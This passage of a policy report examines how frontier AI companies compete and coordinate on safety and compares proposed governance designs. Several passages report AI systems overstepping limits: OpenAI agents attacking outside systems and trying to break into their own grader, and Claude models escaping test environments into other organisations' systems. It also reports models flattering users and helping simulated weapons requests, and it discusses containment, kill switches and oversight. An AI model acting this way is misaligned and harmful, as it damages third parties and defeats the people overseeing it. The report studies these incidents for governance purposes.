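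The top row closely resembles the leading team in Armstrong's model, which uses its lead to be cautious and has no room for caution once the lead is gone. The bottom row is not in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the other three and covers the situation that worries people most. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise in the second row. Even if all its competitors were careful, the promise would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence of that, and companies keep much of their safety work private.

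The policy does make it harder for executives to use competitors as an excuse. Normally, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the assessment relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Anthropic has since updated the policy several times, reaching version 3.3 in May.

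OpenAI had already added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By early 2026, three of the leading US companies had therefore said in writing that their caution depended partly on their rivals'.

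Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for dropping the pause. Another was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A single project would have the same difficulty measuring risk.

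Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A government project would be better placed to get that help, although a government could also give it to several companies.

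The change hurt trust in company promises generally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought such commitments were worthless. This matters for any later agreement because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can hold back together only if each believes the other will.

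### Evidence that companies compete on safety

The same policy provides some of the best evidence for a race to the top. Within a few months of its first publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies also built filters to block help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic had built to meet its own standard. Lawmakers then borrowed the idea, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and can fine them if they don't.

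The practice of publishing a safety framework spread from one company to its rivals and then into law in about two years. It was fairly easy to adopt, because a company can publish a framework without delaying anything and usually gets to decide how strict the framework is. Under competition, even Anthropic did not keep the unconditional pause, which was the demanding part of its original policy.

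Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the pressure works largely through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. But the mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. It would disappear if a single project did all frontier research, since a researcher who disapproved of its practices would have no other frontier developer to join.

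Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

News about OpenAI on September 29, 2026, provided evidence for both sides. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had several strong competitors at the time, but their presence did not make its executives heed the warnings.

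### A call to slow down

By then Amodei had decided that careful competition was not enough. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In 2023 he had dismissed a slowdown because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thought that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

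Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

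His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

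Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could confirm to other companies whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, which is the kind of information that helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But nobody had agreed on a pace, and Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone.

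Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, and that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. The companies may therefore have the trust problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe. However, it is easy to support an idea when doing so commits nobody to anything. Critics also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

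In June, Amodei proposed that the government require technical tests of frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for airplanes. In November he went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. He still thought stopping altogether was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. His proposal would put the companies under a common rule but keep them separate.

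### The White House Accord

The companies got something much weaker. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The fullest account of its terms is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

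1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
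4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this, receives reports from everyone involved, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

This structure is sensible on paper. NASA lacked a similar one before the Columbia accident, when its safety staff depended on the programs they were meant to check. The accord also includes xAI, which had not joined the main industry safety body by 2025. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and creates no new legal duties.

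The accord doesn't limit how fast companies can develop models either. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring worked as intended while the company trained its next model as fast as it could. This is why Gan's model predicts that the accord would not slow the race. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

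The accord covers the five US developers with the most computing power, plus the company that makes most of their chips. No Chinese developer signed it, nor did the smaller companies and universities that can modify open-weight models. It therefore shows that a president can quickly get the leading US companies to agree on auditing, but not whether those companies would also have signed a limit on speed.

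### What competitors may legally agree on

Even companies that wanted to slow down together would have a legal problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may discourage useful cooperation even when the law would allow it. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said in joint guidelines that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

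Felstead lists forms of cooperation that carry very different legal risks, from testing each other's models and reporting incidents to sharing computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. US courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and federal law limits the damages research partners can face if they register their project with the government. Sharing a safety test or a warning therefore carries fairly low legal risk, as long as the companies don't also exchange prices or product plans.

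An agreement to hold back products is legally much riskier. Courts often treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether they did any good. Arguing that the limit makes people safer may not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, which the association said would lead to cheap bids and dangerous buildings. No court has decided how these principles apply to an agreement to train AI models more slowly. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

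Competitors have legal ways to seek a slower pace. They can jointly lobby Congress for a speed limit, because antitrust law generally doesn't cover lobbying. The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. So the same law that a president might use to build a single project could also help separate companies coordinate. Felstead proposes new laws modeled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Any such protection would have to exclude agreements to weaken safeguards, such as the carmakers' alleged deal on pollution controls.

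### Planning for a disaster

Most company policies are about preventing disasters. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, asks what the companies would do together if prevention failed. Each company has its own triggers for adding safeguards or stopping a release, but none knows in much detail how the others would respond to an emergency. If a model copied itself out of a company's computers but then failed to improve itself, its developer, rival companies, cloud providers and government agencies might all need to act, and some of them would not have discussed the subject with each other before.

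Mengesha thinks companies invest too little in this kind of preparation because each would pay the full cost of its plans while everyone shared the benefit. A company that moves fast can win customers, but nobody pays it extra for helping the industry recover from a shock. Detailed plans also limit what executives can do later and reveal trade-offs they might prefer to keep vague.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to avoid it. AI companies are in a similar position because they don't know how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds shows how great that uncertainty can be.

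As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A government body would publish a set of scenarios, and each company, cloud provider and agency would state in advance what would make it act and what it would do. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own stated conditions were met. Nobody has tried this for AI. The proposal borrows from nuclear safety, where countries classify accidents on a common scale, and from public health, where they must report certain outbreaks within a set time.

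A single project would have fewer developers to coordinate in an emergency. It would still depend on power companies, hospitals and foreign governments, so it would need much of the same planning.

### When rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards that ordinary users face, so the tests showed more of how the models themselves behaved.

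Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved at least as well overall as its own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, were much more willing to cooperate with simulated users who wanted help with things like biological weapons or terrorist attacks. Nearly all the models from both companies, with o3 the main exception, sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted some other attempts to get around their safeguards less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. On questions designed to tempt models into making up facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

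These findings were useful, and each company published unflattering facts about its own products. Felstead points out that joint testing can reveal blind spots unique to one laboratory. But both companies had already released the models they tested, so any mistakes had already reached the public. The tests also covered only finished models, not the training that produced them. And the companies cooperated while in a commercial dispute. That August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

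Companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum funds outside safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them. By contrast, NASA publishes aviation incident reports after removing the names.

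### What outsiders can see

Independent evaluators can examine an AI company more closely than its rivals can. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

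These reviews are still experimental because nobody has a well-established procedure for them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require a review but that it was already running trials. Embedded evaluators could see even more, because they would watch the work as it happened instead of reading the company's account.

An outside investigator doesn't have to be a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident, and Amodei cites its work in his essay. Anthropic's policy asks for reviewers who know how safety tests can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers must not disclose trade secrets, but they can publish criticism of the report and of how the company handled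 the review. A single project could accept reviewers on the same terms, and a legislature could require it to.

Still, competition may help evaluators get access. A company with rivals has to worry that customers, investors and job applicants might see a refusal as a bad sign. A single project would have less to lose by refusing. An evaluator that works with several companies can also compare them, and it can risk offending one of them. If there were only one developer, every evaluator of frontier AI would depend on it for access, much as Morton Thiokol's engineers depended on NASA.

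The present system has a similar weakness, because companies mostly choose their own reviewers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions apply. Competition between companies doesn't solve this problem, but a law giving evaluators a right of access could, whether there were several companies or only one.

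### How many independent developers are there?

Five companies can check one another only if they tend to make different mistakes, but at least three recently made a similar one by failing to contain models they were testing. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a testing environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

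One company's disclosure may have prompted the others to search their own records. If so, having several companies helped expose a common fault. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. But sealing off a dangerous model during a test is one of the most basic precautions, and competition had not led any of these three companies to do this properly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to measure how often they made the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and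 more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for how often good models agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, they are nearly halfway from 81% to 100%, so their similarity score is a little under 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for differences in ability. A company that uses a rival's model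 to check its own may therefore get a more lenient review than it expects.

Neither study measured the mistakes that matter most here, such as deceiving supervisors. Two models could choose the same wrong answer in a history quiz and still differ in whether they deceive their supervisors. Both studies also used models that are now well out of date. If errors have continued to converge as models improve, today's models may have more similar errors than those did.

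By a standard statistical formula, if n reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average opinion is about as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) fully independent reviewers. Five developers' average judgment would then be about as informative as that of 2.5 independent developers if the correlation were 0.25, or 1.7 if it were 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation for safety judgments, and it probably differs from one kind of danger to another.

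The developers have plenty of reasons to think alike. They train similar kinds of models on similar data, and researchers often move between them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Felstead notes that companies now compete aggressively for staff with huge pay packages. This movement spreads good safety practices, as Amodei hopes, but researchers who change jobs can also bring their previous employer's blind spots. A merger would probably increase this overlap in thinking, but keeping the companies separate does not remove it. A sixth developer that hired from the other five and copied their methods would add little independent judgment.

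## Designs that combine central control with independent checks

Several researchers have tried to design an institution that could slow down when necessary and still learn of its own mistakes. Nobody has developed frontier AI under any of these designs, so the case for each rests on interviews, comparisons with older institutions, and argument. The designs can be compared by who may train a frontier model, who may stop the training, who may inspect it, and who receives the findings.

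### Brakes inside a US government project

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but doesn't say how many people took part or how much they agreed. She also borrowed from agencies that handle nuclear safety and urgent intelligence. Her seven safety features are reporting rules, pause procedures, an expert board, auditors and risk monitors, an office for foreign crises, a project to verify treaties, and a plan for using AI in research.

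Only the government project would train frontier models. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt.

The board would vote at several checkpoints, including before training, before staff use a new model, and before the model gets access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. NASA's managers instead expected engineers to prove that the shuttle Columbia was in danger.

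An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Urgent findings would go to the president and the board at the same time. The model for this is CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel from outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. If the board confirmed a grave danger, the US would tell China that it had paused and, ideally, show the evidence.

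All of these people would work for, or owe their appointment to, one government. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board much as the US chooses its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve a risky model alone. But the board would rule only on technical safety, so it could not stop a president from using a well-aligned model to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse says this danger deserves serious attention but leaves it outside her analysis.

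She also admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she thinks its leaders should accept that.

### Sharing control among allies

Bringing in other countries is one way to restrain a president. William MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, is called "Intelsat for AGI" after the international consortium that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. He compared the plan with a US-only project, regulated companies and a project led by the United Nations, then drafted a treaty to give critics something concrete to criticize. He expects many of the details to be wrong.

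MacAskill thinks his proposed project would be more legitimate than a US-only project and less likely to produce a dictatorship, but slower and harder to keep secret. He thinks it would be easier to set up than a UN project and would not depend on the Security Council, but would be less legitimate and less likely to include China.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build its models. A member country would need permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project, and inspectors would have to verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models. Those that didn't would lose all AI-related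 trade with members.

Half of the data centers would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six of the nine. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run.

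The voting rules could let the US make major decisions alone. The US would own 52% of the project, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, the US would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77), just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. The rule that two-thirds of the founders must also agree would prevent this, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out, though adding it would take only one sentence. The draft also names no outside inspectors for the project's own models, so member governments would have to rely largely on what the project told them.

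In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar alliance but expects the US to make the decisions. He thinks the US government would not risk being outvoted, so allies and companies would have to settle for consultation and the right to leave. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and the US keeps control. That program is also notorious for delays and overspending.

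Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse. It came second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgment, and he says he doesn't intend them to settle the debate.

His partnership would begin with a pilot and grow in stages. It would not ban private training runs, but chipmakers would increasingly sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Licensed companies in each country could then adapt the finished models and sell access to them. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants could oversee the partnership and the licensees. The partnership could also reassure China that no surprise was coming by sharing edited versions of its risk assessments.

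Each new stage would need funding every year or two, which would give the allies regular chances to refuse. But they could lose that influence when they needed it most, because the computers would be on US soil under US guard, and an ally that left could not take the model with it. Belfield points out that allies make much of the equipment the project would need, including the most advanced chips. Threatening to withhold that equipment would be effective while the next model mattered more than the current one, but not if the current model were already powerful enough to dominate other countries. MacAskill's kill switches are meant for that situation.

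Belfield acknowledges that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one and make their approaches less varied. But he argues that rising costs are already concentrating the industry.

### Public laboratories alongside the companies

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Belfield's alliance is sometimes called that, although he thinks the comparison is poor because CERN's physics has little military use, so rival countries can safely share it. Most of the European plans would add a public laboratory and leave the companies in place.

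The most detailed of these designs is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The think tank reviewed research on how to organize science, spoke to governments and industry, and commissioned a legal analysis. The proposed laboratory would pursue several ambitious ideas at once, doing some of the work in-house and paying outside groups for the rest. Member countries would have ultimate control. One board of independent experts would check that the work followed the laboratory's mission, another would review the scaling and release of its systems, and both would give feedback in public. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion.

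This laboratory could stop its own work but nobody else's. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the same objection to any CERN-style project, arguing that it would still have competitors unless governments also agreed to ban them. The paper adds that secrets would be hard to keep with staff from many countries. The blueprint addresses secrecy with tiers of membership that limit who sees sensitive work. Its only answer to the problem of competitors is the hope that good research on trustworthy AI would influence the whole field. The laboratory is also supposed to make Europe more competitive from its first day, which could push it to hurry, as competition from Celera pushed the public genome project.

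The European Union has so far built something much smaller. In October 2025 it presented a strategy for AI in science as a step toward a CERN for AI. Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* objected that the strategy tried to do too much at once, and that Europe had to choose between giving academics computing power, funding bold outside projects and building a true frontier laboratory. The following month the EU launched RAISE, a "virtual institute" with €107 million for a pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). That is about a third of 1% of the blueprint's budget. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes RAISE as a distributed network, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) reports that it was still in its pilot phase in June 2026. The closest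 thing to a central training effort is a competition, announced in the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), that will fund one project to train a European frontier model.

*A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a mathematician's opinion piece, calls for publicly funded frontier systems that any researcher could use. It appeared in September 2026, after OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Koukoulopoulos worries that scientists have to type unpublished ideas into company products, and that only a few people chosen by the companies can use the best models. He wants Canada and the EU to build a public system together, though he accepts that it would not stop the companies from continuing their own work. The piece is about science rather than safety, but scientists with their own frontier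 model could also test claims about AI without asking a company's permission.

In a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries, independent of companies and of any single government. They would study how to build safe AI and how to defend against dangerous AI built by others. With several laboratories, one could fail or come under the control of someone ambitious without ruining the whole effort. The laboratories would share findings with each other but keep the most dangerous ones from the public.

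Governments have not built this network. In June 2025 Bengio founded one laboratory himself, a nonprofit called LawZero, with about $30 million from donors. It is working on an AI system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could help supervise other systems. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least a thousand times as much money. A small laboratory can still do useful safety research, but it can't inspect the largest models unless their owners grant access or a law requires them to.

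### Leaving development with companies

In a working paper, Bostrom prefers to leave development with companies because property and company law are old and well tested, while a new institution might fail under pressure. He reached this view by comparing his model with projects like the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat.

In his model, one or more companies would train frontier models, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. He doesn't say whether one company or several would be better. The host government, probably the US, could block a dangerous product or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. The government could also place officials inside the companies, because AI may move too fast for ordinary regulation. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

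Bostrom thinks foreign countries would have less reason to race against or sabotage a project they partly owned. He also challenges the idea that nationalization is fairer, since a US government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He calculates that even if every American had an equal stake, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be 0.96, higher than his rough estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

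Those figures describe who owns shares, and votes could be distributed quite differently. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to the founders, carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but he doesn't explain why founders would agree to that.

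Another reason for doubt, from Forethought's note on world government, is that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. The note also says the government would probably take over a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without consulting other countries. To guard against such a takeover, Bostrom suggests putting some data centers abroad and giving a group of countries digital keys, so that the computers would keep running only while enough of those countries approved.

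His other protection against a takeover is to have politicians and wealthy people own shares so that they will oppose a seizure. This may create a conflict of interest, because these shareholders would lose money in a long pause and some of them would be the officials who had to order it.

In the discussion of Forethought's 2024 post, one contributor proposed dividing the work between a single project and more than five private companies. The project would do all the initial pre-training and safety tests, along with any further training they required. The law would forbid it to do anything else. The companies would adapt its models, test them for particular uses and sell them.

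Under the proposal, Western companies could not race each other to do larger pre-training runs. The project could not sell products, charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. The companies would also have good reason to look for faults in the model because their business would depend on it, although a fault they all missed would end up in every product. The proposal calls for close monitoring of the project but does not specify who should do it.

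The proposal is out of date in one respect, because its rule covers only pre-training. Pre-training used to produce most of a model's abilities, but by early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations was reporting that progress depended heavily on later training and on giving models more time to reason. Companies could compete on both without breaking the rule. A wider rule could cover any large training run, but it would leave the companies less to do and give the central project more power. That project would already have AI agents capable of AI research, and according to the proposal, more work is needed to find out whether anyone could limit the project's power.

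### Four tests

The table compares the designs as their authors describe them, assuming that governments carry them out faithfully.

| Design | Removes the race? | Keeps independent checks? | Survives a bad leader? | Can stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US project with an expert board (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Within the US | Partly: auditors and board serve the same government | Not if the leader is the president | Yes, and any technician can start a pause |
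| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Among members | Weakly: no outside inspectors named | Better, since allies have kill switches | Yes |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Among allies, in stages | Yes, if an international agency inspects it | Only while the US needs its allies | Yes, especially between stages |
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | No | Yes | Yes, because other developers remain | Only its own work |
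| Nonprofit network (Bengio) | No | Yes | Yes | Only its own work |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Only with one company | Partly: officials inside, investors outside | Depends on who holds the votes | Yes, if the host government acts |
| One trainer, many builders | Only in pre-training | Yes, from the companies | Only if the legal limits hold | Pre-training only |

The designs that do most to end the race also depend most on a few leaders. The public laboratories avoid that problem by not intervening in the race. Belfield's design comes closest to passing all four tests, but it needs an inspection agency that doesn't exist and allies whose influence may not last.

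The ability to stop a project also depends on how many members must agree to stop it. Suppose that any of MacAskill's nine founding countries could shut down the data centers alone, and that each had an independent 5% chance per year of doing so for a bad reason, such as winning a trade dispute. The chance of a wrongful shutdown would then be 37% every year. Under a rule like Bostrom's, which would require six of the nine countries to agree, that chance would be close to zero, but five governments with good evidence of danger could not stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for staff, which lets one person stop the work briefly but requires wider agreement to keep it stopped, could work for countries too.

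Most of these checks don't require merging the companies. A law could make five separate companies present safety cases at fixed checkpoints, give their engineers the right to pause a training run, and split the keys to their data centers among several holders. An enforced common rule could also set a single threshold for pausing, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers a key advantage of a government project.

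China is outside nearly all of these designs, at least at first. MacAskill would let it join, and Bostrom would let it buy shares, but both think it might build its own systems anyway. A lasting pause would therefore need an agreement that each side could check, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate US laboratory to work on verification. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but nothing physical in a data center shows whether its chips have run a permitted or a forbidden program, so the chips themselves might have to enforce the limits. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work, and a RAND study estimating that development and deployment would take several years. Rivals have worked together on verification before. In 1988, while still building nuclear weapons against each other,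 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground explosions.
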